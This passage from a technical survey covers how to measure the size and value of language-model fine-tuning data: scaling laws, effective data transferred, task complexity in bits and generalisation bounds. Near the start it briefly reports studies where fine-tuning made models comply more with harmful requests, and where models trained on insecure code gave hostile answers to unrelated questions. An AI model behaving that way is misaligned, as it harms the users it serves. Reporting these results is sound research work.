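The model could make some of these gains without training on conventional mathematics problems. Ren and colleagues also trained it on long solutions to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Its accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.5% on competition mathematics and from 44.1% to 53.0% on GPQA. The model could not have answered GPQA's biology questions by recalling solutions to a number game, so it must have carried over something more general, such as checking a result or trying another approach.

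The recovery depended on the base model and the training settings. InternLM2.5-20B, a weaker base model, gained almost nothing in mathematics from Countdown, and its IFEval score fell after training on the mathematics problems. Qwen3-14B-Base lost accuracy on most benchmarks, including mathematics, when trained for 16 epochs at twice the usual learning rate, without reducing the rate towards the end. Training on long chains of reasoning also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. The results refute the claim that SFT can only memorise, but showing that it generalises as well as reinforcement learning would require training the same model both ways on the same problems.

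In one case, repeats were a poor substitute for new examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then sometimes gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. Models trained on as few as 500 of the examples did this less, even after more epochs.

The results may differ because of how far the behaviour had to generalise. Kopiczko and colleagues trained and tested on reasoning, whereas Betley and colleagues trained on code and tested general conversation. A model can fit a few examples by learning something narrow about those particular programs, but a general disposition to cause harm may be the simpler way to fit thousands, much as a general rule became the simpler solution when the string-rewriting models had enough distinct rules. If so, the value of a repeat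 would depend on the test as well as the training set. One could check this by training models on 500 examples for 12 epochs and on 6,000 for one, then measuring how often they write insecure code and how often they give harmful answers elsewhere.

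## Counting the data that pre-training stands in for

Counts of examples, tokens and epochs leave out pre-training, even though a fine-tuned model has learned far more from its pre-training text than from its fine-tuning set. One way to include pre-training is to estimate how much extra data a model without it would need to do equally well, and add that to the size of the fine-tuning set. The effective size of the same 1,000 pairs could then be very large for one model and small for another.

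### Effective data transferred

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured this amount for models that predict Python code. The measurement has three steps:

1. Pre-train a model on English text, fine-tune it on D_F characters of Python, and record its loss on held-out Python.
2. Train models of the same size from scratch on increasing amounts of Python, and plot their loss against the amount.
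3. Find the amount at which a model trained from scratch reaches the recorded loss. Subtracting D_F gives the effective data transferred, D_T.

For small fine-tuning sets, the results followed a power law,

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

where N is the number of parameters, not counting embeddings. The law held for sets up to about a tenth of the size at which more Python would hardly help a model of that size. Hernandez and colleagues fitted the constants for two kinds of pre-training:

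| Pre-training data | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half code in other languages | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

For a model with 40 million parameters, pre-trained on text and fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the law gives

D_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters

Pre-training stands in for about 475 times as much Python as the fine-tuning set contains. The loss curves give a ratio of about 1,000 for this case, so the fitted law's estimate is too low by about a factor of two. When the pre-training data includes code, the law gives about 545 million characters.

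Because α is small, D_T grows slowly as fine-tuning data is added. Ten times as much Python raises D_T by only half, while doubling the size of the model raises it by 30%. Hernandez and colleagues take a smaller α as a sign that the two kinds of data are closer together. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026), which applied the method to six tasks with heart recordings, interprets the exponent in the opposite way. Pre-training saved data on all six tasks, but the paper takes a low exponent of 0.42 on a task further from the pre-training data as evidence of limited transfer. The exponent describes only how D_T changes as the fine-tuning set grows, so k is also needed to measure how much transfer took place.

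Web text already contains some Python, which could have inflated the result. Without fine-tuning, the larger models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained on an amount of it equal to 0.3% of their pre-training text. To check whether the text simply contained that much, Hernandez and colleagues added another 0.3%. The effective amount should then have doubled, but it rose 4.5-fold, and they concluded that most of the effect was transfer from English. However, the added Python evidently raised the effective amount by about 3.5 times its own size. At that rate, stray Python making up less than 0.1% of the text could account for the whole effect. Measurements on chatbots would have the same problem with instruction data in the pre-training text.

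### A slow start

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, bring pre-training into the learning curve itself. They fine-tuned 30 models with up to 7 billion parameters on sets of 200 to 1.6 million examples. On logarithmic axes, a power law gives a curve that is steepest at the start. Many of the measured curves instead began with a shallow slope and became steeper later. The researchers therefore added a term, the pre-learned data size D_l, to the usual law:

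L(D) = B / (D_l + D^β) + E

Here D is the number of examples, E is the lowest loss the model could reach with unlimited data, and B and β are fitted constants. The average error was 0.007, compared with 0.036 for the older law, which has the same number of constants.

Without fine-tuning, the loss is E + B/D_l. Training on D examples then removes a share of the excess over E equal to

D^β / (D_l + D^β)

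Half of the excess is gone when D equals D_l^(1/β). As an illustration, take two models whose loss could fall from 3.0 to 0.5, with β = 0.5 for both:

| Examples | Loss if D_l = 100 | Loss if D_l = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 100 | 2.77 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 2.40 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 1.75 | 0.52 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

The first 100 examples remove 9% of the excess loss in the first model and 91% in the second. The law adds D_l to D^β rather than to D, so D_l is not a number of examples. In the first model, a D_l of 100 corresponds to 10,000 examples.

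D_l is also a poor guide to how much a model has learned in pre-training. If everything else is equal, a larger D_l lowers the starting loss, as expected, but it also delays the steep phase, while Lin and colleagues report that stronger models reach that phase earlier. B, β and E also differ between models, so D_l alone cannot rank them.

The measured losses vary just as widely, even for a single model. The table shows LaMini-GPT-1.5B, a version of GPT-2 with instruction tuning, on three datasets, and Microsoft's Phi-2 on one of them:

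| Model and task | 0 examples | 200 | 800 | 12,800 | 1.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMini-GPT, writing headlines | 4.053 | 2.041 | 1.927 | 1.703 | 1.299 |
| LaMini-GPT, FLAN instructions | 4.046 | 3.293 | 3.202 | 2.751 | 1.530 |
| LaMini-GPT, English to Chinese | 2.742 | 2.710 | 2.653 | 2.327 | 0.790 |
| Phi-2, English to Chinese | 1.857 | 2.272 | 1.987 | 1.507 | 0.799 |

The first 200 examples gave LaMini-GPT 73% of its total improvement on headlines, 30% on FLAN and less than 2% on translation. Much of the early gain on headlines probably came from learning the format, since the headlines are short and all in lower case.

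If performance stays flat over a range of small training sets, the model may therefore have finished learning or barely begun. LaMini-GPT's translation loss fell by only 0.22 between 200 and 3,200 examples, out of an eventual drop of 1.95. Zhou and colleagues' test with Stack Exchange answers also increased the data 16-fold, but their model already answered well, so it had more likely finished learning. This is less certain for Harada and colleagues' benchmarks, where 1,000 and 20,000 examples could both fall in the slow early phase. Testing the base model and one trained on a much larger set would distinguish the two cases.

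Small sets can also mislead a developer choosing a base model. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned every model on 1/512 of the FLAN data, the results correlated at only 0.16 with performance after training on all of it. Extrapolating from several subset sizes, excluding those that seemed to fall in the slow phase, raised the correlation to 0.46.

As with Je and Raffel's curves, the logarithmic axis makes the slow phase look flat, so the flatness is not evidence of a critical data size. The first 800 translation examples lowered LaMini-GPT's loss about four times as much per example as those between 12,800 and 25,600. Under the rectified law, too, each example lowers the loss by less than the one before it, as long as β is at most 1.

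Phi-2 does not fit the law in this range. The law allows loss only to decrease as examples are added, but Phi-2's loss rose with the first 200 examples and did not fall below its starting value until the set reached 3,200. Training on a small set can evidently disrupt what a model learned in pre-training before the model learns anything better from it.

### How many examples a prompt is worth

A prompt can make a model's existing knowledge easier to use, and one can measure that benefit in examples too. *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (Le Scao and Rush, 2021) compares two ways of fine-tuning RoBERTa-large, a pre-trained model with 355 million parameters. The first added a new output layer that chose between the labels and had to learn from the examples what each label meant. The second used a prompt to turn the task into a sentence with a blank, which the model filled with a word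 such as "yes" or "no".

For each accuracy a, let n_head(a) and n_prompt(a) be the numbers of examples that the two methods need. Over the range from a₁ to a₂ that both methods reach, the prompt's average advantage is

1/(a₂ − a₁) × ∫ [n_head(a) − n_prompt(a)] da

The prompt's average advantage, measured in examples, is the area between the two learning curves divided by the height of that area. If the new layer needed 500 more examples than the prompt at every level of performance, the average would be 500. As a control, Le Scao and Rush replaced the answer words with random first names, which carry no information about the labels until the model has trained on them.

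| Task | Advantage of the prompt, in examples | Advantage with names as answers |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, whether one sentence implies another | 3,506 | 3,355 |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions on a passage | 752 | 453 |
| RTE, a smaller test of implication | 282 | −122 |
| CB, a very small test of implication | 90 | 12 |
| WiC, whether a word has the same sense twice | −424 | −70 |

On MNLI, using names as the answer words worked almost as well as using real words, so nearly all the prompt's benefit came from the wording around the blank. On RTE and CB, which have far fewer training examples, the benefit depended on the meaning of the answer words. The WiC prompt reduced performance. The figures also depend on how accuracy is scaled: giving more weight to gains at high accuracy raises the prompt's value on MNLI and CB but lowers it on BoolQ.

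The method could work for instruction tuning because both versions start from the same pre-trained weights, so it doesn't require a model trained from scratch. One could fine-tune a base model on increasing numbers of pairs until it matches the same base model with the URIAL prompt. That would give the value of URIAL in pairs, though not the value of pre-training as a whole.

### Counting one kind of fine-tuning data as another

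Fine-tuning sets often mix several subjects, and an example of one may help with another. Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, adapt effective data transferred to this case. For a subject with n tokens of its own and m tokens from all the others, they write the loss as

L = C × (n + k × m^α)^(−β) + E

The term k × m^α converts the other data into an equivalent number of tokens on the subject itself. The constants were fitted for Llama 3.2 3B with 660,000 tokens each of general instructions, mathematics and code. With these constants, the 1.32 million tokens of mathematics and code are equivalent to only about 340 tokens of general instructions, and the 1.32 million tokens of instructions and code are equivalent to about 22 tokens of mathematics.

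These tiny values are weak evidence about actual transfer. For each subject, Li and colleagues varied n over five sizes but kept m the same. With m fixed, k × m^α is a single number, so many combinations of k and α fit equally well. They also had to fit five constants to five results. To measure transfer, the experiment would have to vary the amount of other data as well.

Another of their experiments suggests that transfer can be large. For a medical chatbot trained on 10 million tokens, their method selected a mixture of 68% general instructions and 32% medical questions. A model trained on this mixture answered 76.8% of medical test questions correctly, compared with 76.4% for one trained only on medical data. Replacing two-thirds of the medical data evidently did not lower accuracy, though the difference is too small to show that the mixture was better.

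However, the formula does not explain that recommendation. Li and colleagues fitted the constants under the requirement that the general data be worth no more than an equal amount of medical data. They also assumed that α is below 1, so each further general token is worth less than the last. Under those conditions, the lowest medical loss would come from a mixture with fewer than 660,000 general tokens, under 7% of the budget.

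### Applying the measure to instruction following

Hernandez and colleagues could train models from scratch on Python because they had 22 billion characters of it. A model trained from scratch on instruction pairs would have to learn English, facts about the world and the habit of answering, all from those pairs. It would learn almost none of this from 1,000 pairs. How many would be enough is unclear, but it might take billions, and most of them would go toward teaching the model language and knowledge.

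The resulting number would mostly measure how much general knowledge a chatbot needs and depend little on the fine-tuning set. In the Python case, the fitted law and the loss curves differed by a factor of two, which is more than the 50% gain the law predicts from ten times as much fine-tuning data. An error of that size would hide the difference between 1,000 and 10,000 pairs.

Effective data transferred is based on loss, so it also may not match how well a model follows instructions. Li and colleagues changed the proportions of subjects in Tulu 3's fine-tuning set and trained Llama 3.1 70B on the new mixture. Perplexity on held-out examples of precise instructions improved from 2.17 to 2.06, but the score on IFEval, which tests such instructions, fell from 65.3 to 51.2. The new mixture therefore had a larger effective size for this skill when measured by loss but a smaller one when measured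 by IFEval. Li and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted because the new mixture repeated the few available examples of precise instructions many times.

LaMini-GPT shows a similar problem. Its developers fine-tuned GPT-2 on instruction data drawn from a collection of 2.58 million examples. Before any training on FLAN, the 1.5-billion-parameter version had a slightly higher loss on FLAN's answers than the original GPT-2 of the same size (4.05 versus 3.93). After 200 FLAN examples, both had a loss of about 3.3. By this measure, the earlier instruction data was worth almost nothing, perhaps because LaMini-GPT had learned to answer in a different style.

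Even with an agreed measure of success, the effective size of the *LIMA* set would depend on the model and the task. Under the law for Python, when the fine-tuning set has 300,000 characters, pre-training stands in for 142 million more characters in a model with 40 million parameters, but only 59 million in a model with 4 million. LaMini-GPT's three learning curves show that the value also changes with the task. A developer who changes the base model therefore has to measure effective data transferred again.

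### When more pre-training makes fine-tuning worse

If pre-training stands in for fine-tuning data, a model with more pre-training should need fewer examples. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) adds the number of pre-training steps to the law and defines a transfer gap using the limit that fine-tuned models approach as pre-training continues indefinitely. But more pre-training does not always bring a model closer to such a limit.

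Hernandez and colleagues had already found an exception in models with 1 million parameters, which did better without pre-training when given more than 100 million characters of Python. They called this ossification, suggesting that pre-training had left the weights less able to adapt. D_T is negative in this case. The finding has little bearing on small instruction sets, because these models had far more Python than they could use.

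Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) give a more relevant case in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, from different points in pre-training and fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with an assistant. The base model kept improving until pre-training ended at 3 trillion tokens. But after instruction tuning, the final copy did up to 3% worse than the copy from 2.3 trillion tokens on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% worse on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Overall, it did about as well as a model with half as much pre-training.

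Poor fine-tuning settings are an unlikely cause, because Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each copy. They attribute the decline to growing sensitivity to changes in the weights. In experiments with models of 15 to 90 million parameters, they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had been pre-trained, the more the noise raised its loss on web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also raised this loss more in models that had been pre-trained for longer. A lower learning rate reduced the increase but sometimes left the model worse at the new task.

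The decline did not appear in OLMo-7B, which Springer and colleagues also tested up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the larger model may not have reached the point where the decline begins. Even OLMo-1B kept improving with longer pre-training when they fine-tuned it to answer questions about images, although its older abilities deteriorated more. Effective data transferred would not capture that damage, because it only measures performance on the new task.

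Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the number of tokens is not the main cause. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, and this appears to make a model's predictions more sensitive to small changes in its weights. In SmolLM3-3B, whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pre-training, the damage from fine-tuning rose sharply just as the rate began to fall. This evidence is correlational and comes mostly from models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

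Lowering the learning rate may not be the full explanation either. Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all their small models, and those with longer pre-training were still more sensitive. But a longer run also spends more steps at low rates, so the two explanations are hard to separate. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model at different learning rates to the same loss on the fine-tuning set, lower rates preserved more of its general abilities.

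How much the same pre-training text helps a fine-tuned model can therefore depend on the learning rates in both stages. One could test this by measuring the effective data transferred for successive pre-training checkpoints of one model, at several fine-tuning rates. If the effective data transferred fell in later checkpoints even at the best rate, the extra pre-training itself would have reduced the benefit of pre-training on the new task.

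## Measuring the training set in bits

Counting a training set in bits requires only the base model, whereas measuring effective data transferred requires training a model from scratch. The base model can compress text it already predicts well into few bits, because that text contains little that is new to it.

### From probabilities to bits

Arithmetic coding uses a model's probabilities to compress text. Suppose the model gives the two tokens of a response probabilities of 1/2 and 1/1,024. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens, giving each a slice as wide as its probability. It keeps the slice for the actual first token, here half the interval, and divides that among the possible second tokens in the same way. The slice for the actual second token is 1/2 × 1/1,024 = 1/2,048 wide. Any number inside it identifies both tokens, and writing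 one down takes about log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, 1 for the first token and 10 for the second. Anyone with the same model can repeat the divisions to recover the text from that number.

The compressed length of a response is therefore its fine-tuning loss in bits, to within a bit or two. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 99% after "The capital of France is", that token adds about 0.01 bits.

Shi and colleagues' experiments give a rough figure for the *LIMA* set. After training on it, Llama 2 7B had a loss of 1.37 nats, or about 2 bits, per response token. At that rate, the 685,000 response tokens take about 1.4 million bits, or 170 kilobytes, which is roughly an eighth of what they would take without context. The figure would be somewhat higher for the base model.

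### The shortest program for a task

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues use bits to measure how much information it takes to do a task. They define a task T by a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. Its complexity at a target score δ is

C(T, δ) = min { length of P : average score of program P on T ≥ δ }

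A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems on its own must contain arithmetic and enough English to read the questions, so it is presumably very long. If the program can also use a language model with weights θ, it may need little more than a prompt. The conditional complexity, C(T, δ | θ), is the length of the shortest such program, not counting the model. The unconditional complexity minus the conditional complexity is the amount of information the model contains about the task.

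No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short ones. Their programs are Python scripts together with any data that the scripts load, and software libraries count as free. They built them in three ways:

- Some programs contain compressed training data. The script decompresses a batch with the model, trains the model on it, and uses the updated model to decompress the next batch. The sets ranged from 8 examples to the full training data.
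- Others contain a trained adapter, stored at 16 bits per parameter or at a lower precision chosen during training.
- The rest contain a compressed prompt with a few worked examples and, in some cases, a description of the task, as in URIAL.

Measuring the training set in bits counts repeated passes differently from the methods in earlier sections. A second epoch adds no data to the file, because the script can reuse what it has already decompressed. By this measure, Kopiczko and colleagues' 400 examples are a far smaller training set than their 51,200, however many times the model trains on them. Masked instructions count in full, because the script requires them as input.

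### Thousands of bits or millions

The experiments used three open base models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3-7B and Olmo3-32B. Without adaptation, they solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's accuracy to 72.2%. A program of about 1.2 million bits raised it to 78.4%, and longer programs did not improve it substantially. In English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

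Following precise instructions took more information. On IFEval, the models reached their top scores with slightly over 10 million bits, about seven times the estimate for the *LIMA* responses. Prompts generally gave the best results at the shortest lengths, training data at medium lengths and adapters at the longest.

Python code takes up most of the bits in the shortest programs. The script for using a prompt takes 3,704 bits and the script for training on compressed data takes 2,832, so at most about 650 or 1,500 of the 4,358 bits can be specific to mathematics, depending on the method. Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove that switching to another programming language changes every length by at most a fixed amount. That amount could matter for a program of about 4,000 bits, although it is negligible for one of 10 million.

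Post-training made the necessary programs much shorter. The pre-trained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score and 25 million to reach its best IFEval score. With the post-trained version, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made almost no difference. SmolLM3's best scores also rose after post-training, from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval.

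Direct practice may explain part of this, since both models' post-training included training data for GSM8K and IFEval. The post-training was also extensive, using 45 billion tokens, or about 180 gigabytes, for the Olmo3 models. The 10,000 bits measure only what a program still has to specify after that training.

### What the hypothesis now claims

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that with a pre-trained model, a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a long one. This version does not require defining "knowledge" or "capability", terms that critics had found vague.

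A task has a different complexity at each target score, so a model can need few bits to reach 72% and many more to gain the next few points. Olmo3-32B needed almost 300 times as many bits to gain its last six points. Accuracy can therefore keep rising with more examples, as Raghavendra and colleagues found in mathematics, even if the model already has the abilities.

The definition also helps to compare earlier evidence. BitDelta compresses the changes from fine-tuning to about 1 bit per parameter. For SmolLM3 that would be 3 billion bits, while the largest training set in the study takes about 30 million, so BitDelta is weaker evidence that fine-tuning adds little than it seemed. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* found superficial knowledge insufficient for mathematics, but it counted only the knowledge that training the output layer could bring out. In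 Vergara-Browne and colleagues' tests, programs built that way were neither short nor accurate, so the method's failure on mathematics does not show that mathematics needs a long program.

But the restated hypothesis is hard to refute, because there is no set length at which a program stops being superficial. Ten million bits is tiny compared with the 24 terabytes of text in Olmo3-7B's pre-training, but larger than the whole *LIMA* set. Vergara-Browne and colleagues report the whole curve of score against length rather than choose a cut-off. They also could not estimate how long a program would have to be without a model, for much the same reason that effective data transferred is hard to measure for instruction following.

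All the measured lengths are upper bounds, and some are probably very loose. SmolLM3 reached its best pre-trained score on GSM8K only with a program of about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of the whole model at 16 bits per parameter. The training data takes only about 30 million bits, so a program that stored the data and repeated the training run would be over a thousand times shorter. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also combined a few training examples with a few trained parameters. This did not produce better programs, but they could not tell whether shorter ones exist.

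### Short descriptions and generalisation

In learning theory, bits limit how much worse a model can do on new cases than on its training set. Suppose that C bits are enough to specify a fine-tuned model, given the base model. There are then at most 2^C models to choose from. For any one of them, chosen in advance, the chance that its error on m random examples falls below its true error by ε or more is at most e^(−2mε²). The chance that this happens to at least one of the 2^C models is at most 2^C times as large. Setting that chance to 5% gives a bound that holds with 95% confidence:

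true error ≤ training error + √[(C × ln 2 + ln 20) / (2m)]

A model with a short description is less likely to have fit the training set by luck, because few models have descriptions that short. Keeping the penalty to 10 percentage points takes about 35 examples per bit of description. By this formula, 1,000 examples are enough for a description of only about 25 bits.

This rules out using the training data itself as the description. A *LIMA* response takes about 1,400 bits on average, so each pair adds far more to C than to m. A useful bound needs a much shorter description of what the model learned from the data.

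Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that the necessary change to a model can be surprisingly small. They allowed the weights to move only along d random directions,

θ = θ₀ + P(v)

where θ₀ is the pre-trained weights, v is a list of d trainable numbers and P is a fixed random projection. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. RoBERTa-large, a model with hundreds of millions of parameters, needed only 207 numbers to judge whether two sentences were paraphrases, and 774 for a similar task with a hundred times as many examples. The intrinsic dimension fell steadily during pre-training and was generally lower for larger models.

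The 90% criterion is lenient. If full fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, 76.5% is enough to pass, although guessing gives 50% on a task with two balanced labels. Aghajanyan and colleagues derived a bound in which the gap grows with √(d/m), ignoring constants. For the paraphrase task, with about 3,700 examples and 16 bits per number, the formula above gives a penalty of 56 points, too large for a useful guarantee. Their bound also covers only models trained along the random directions, not ordinary fine-tuning. *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) proves a similar bound for adapters with some random, fixed weights, in which the gap grows with the square root of the ratio of the adapter's rank to the number of examples.

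More recent updates are smaller still. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to bring a Qwen2.5 model to 91% on GSM8K by training 13 parameters, which take 208 bits. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform as well.

One likely reason is that supervised fine-tuning also teaches the model details of the example answers. On Tan and colleagues' three-digit sums, reinforcement learning reached about the same accuracy, but the model stored only about 57 bits specific to the training examples, compared with 193 under supervised fine-tuning. The wording of the answers matters too. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 models need fewer trainable parameters for GSM8K when the training solutions use more effective styles of reasoning.

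### Guarantees for fine-tuned models

Bounds for whole language models used to require heavy compression. According to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), one approach had to shrink the model more than a hundredfold, which severely hurt its performance. Codes have since improved, and *Requential Coding* (2026) guarantees a gap of at most 0.26 nats per token for a pre-trained model with 247 million parameters.

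Fine-tuning is easier to bound because the base model is fixed in advance and only the bits in the update count. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) fine-tunes models to classify a chatbot's responses as safe or unsafe. Its smallest adapter for Llama Guard 3 8B has one trainable number in each of the model's 32 layers. Storing these numbers at 2 bits each, plus 16 bits for a shared scale, takes 80 bits.

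The table compares their compact adapters, of about 80 to 530 bits, with ordinary adapters on the same model. The guaranteed maximum uses a tighter formula than the one above.

| Labelled examples | Error on new cases, compact adapter | Guaranteed maximum, compact adapter | Error on new cases, ordinary adapter | Guaranteed maximum, ordinary adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 792 | 14.3% | 38.2% | 11.2% | 100% |
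| 1,344 | 13.4% | 25.9% | 8.0% | 100% |
| 28,984 | 17.6% | 23.5% | 10.6% | 100% |
| 300,567 | 18.2% | 20.0% | 14.0% | 100% |

Ordinary adapters had no useful guarantee even with 300,000 examples, because describing them took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits on that dataset. Yet they made fewer errors on new cases every time. Although a short description guarantees a small gap between the error on training examples and the error on new cases, the gap can also be small when the description is long, so the length of an update's description is not enough to tell which model generalises better.

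In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) obtained accuracy guarantees for harder tasks, including mathematics and programming. Their bound depends only on the final update, not on how they found it, so they trained a large adapter first and then trained a tiny one to imitate it. The tiny adapter has 3,984 numbers, each with five possible values, so it takes at most about 9,300 bits to describe. Across four subjects, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's.

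These guarantees depended on very large training sets. At 9,300 bits, the penalty is about 8 points with the 456,000 mathematics problems that Zhu, Alur and Kang used, but it would exceed 100 points with 1,000 problems.

The bounds also assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training set. They can cover new inputs for a known instruction, but not new types of task, where *LIMA*'s success is most surprising. The base model must also be independent of the training examples, so the guarantee can fail if some of them were in the pre-training text.

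### Random data and harmful bits

Random data has more bits than any natural text of the same length, although a model learns nothing general from it. Tan and colleagues trained adapters on random token strings of 704 bits each. An adapter with 197,000 parameters stored about 650,000 bits from 8,192 such strings. On strings outside the training set, the memorised information stayed below 0.25 bits per string.

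Random data takes even more bits when a language model encodes it. Qwen2.5-0.5B is trained to predict ordinary language, so it needs 1,068 bits to encode a string of 704 random bits. At that rate, about 1,300 random strings would take as many bits as all the *LIMA* responses, so compressed length is a poor measure of a training set's effective size.

The generalisation bound handles random data correctly. Suppose a model memorises m labels chosen by coin toss. The labels carry m bits, so C must generally be at least m, and the penalty is at least √(ln 2 / 2), or 59 percentage points. Guessing already achieves an error of 50%, so the bound doesn't show that the model will do better than chance on new examples. The penalty depends on the number of bits the model learned per example, and one bit per example is already too many.

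Task complexity avoids the problem in another way, because the shortest program would leave out random strings, which add length without raising the score. But it measures the task and the base model rather than any particular training set. It can show that 10 million bits are enough for a good IFEval score, but not how much of that a given set of 1,000 pairs provides.

Some of the bits a model learns in fine-tuning can also lower its accuracy. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) trained an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with correct final answers but explanations taken from other problems. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. When they applied heavy lossy compression to the same adapter, accuracy rose to 82.9%, above that of the base model.

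In a related test, the researchers reduced the adapter to a single direction of change per weight matrix. Its accuracy was 81.4% when they stored each number in 1 bit, but only 39.6% at 16 bits. Much of the benefit of 1-bit storage came from making the change smaller, since scaling down the 16-bit version recovered most of the accuracy. Most of the damage came from the strongest directions of change, while weaker ones helped. The researchers corrupted these examples deliberately, so it is unknown whether ordinary mistakes in training data behave the same way.

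For adapters trained on valid data, David and colleagues measured the smallest compressed size that keeps 90% of the improvement in held-out loss. This measure comes closer to counting useful bits. At a fixed number of updates, it grew with the number of distinct training examples, but it also depended on the base model. With the same mathematics data, it was 0.41 bits per adapter parameter for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version with extra mathematical training. For an adapter with 40 million parameters, that is about 16 million and 41 million bits.

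A specialised model does not necessarily need fewer bits, because the measure is relative to each model's own improvement, and preserving 90% of a small gain can take more bits than preserving 90% of a large one. The order of the datasets also varied with the base model. Tagging financial reports took the fewest bits with six of seven base models, but mathematics took fewer with Qwen2.5-7B. David and colleagues could not find a statistic that reliably predicted, before training, how many bits a new base model would need.
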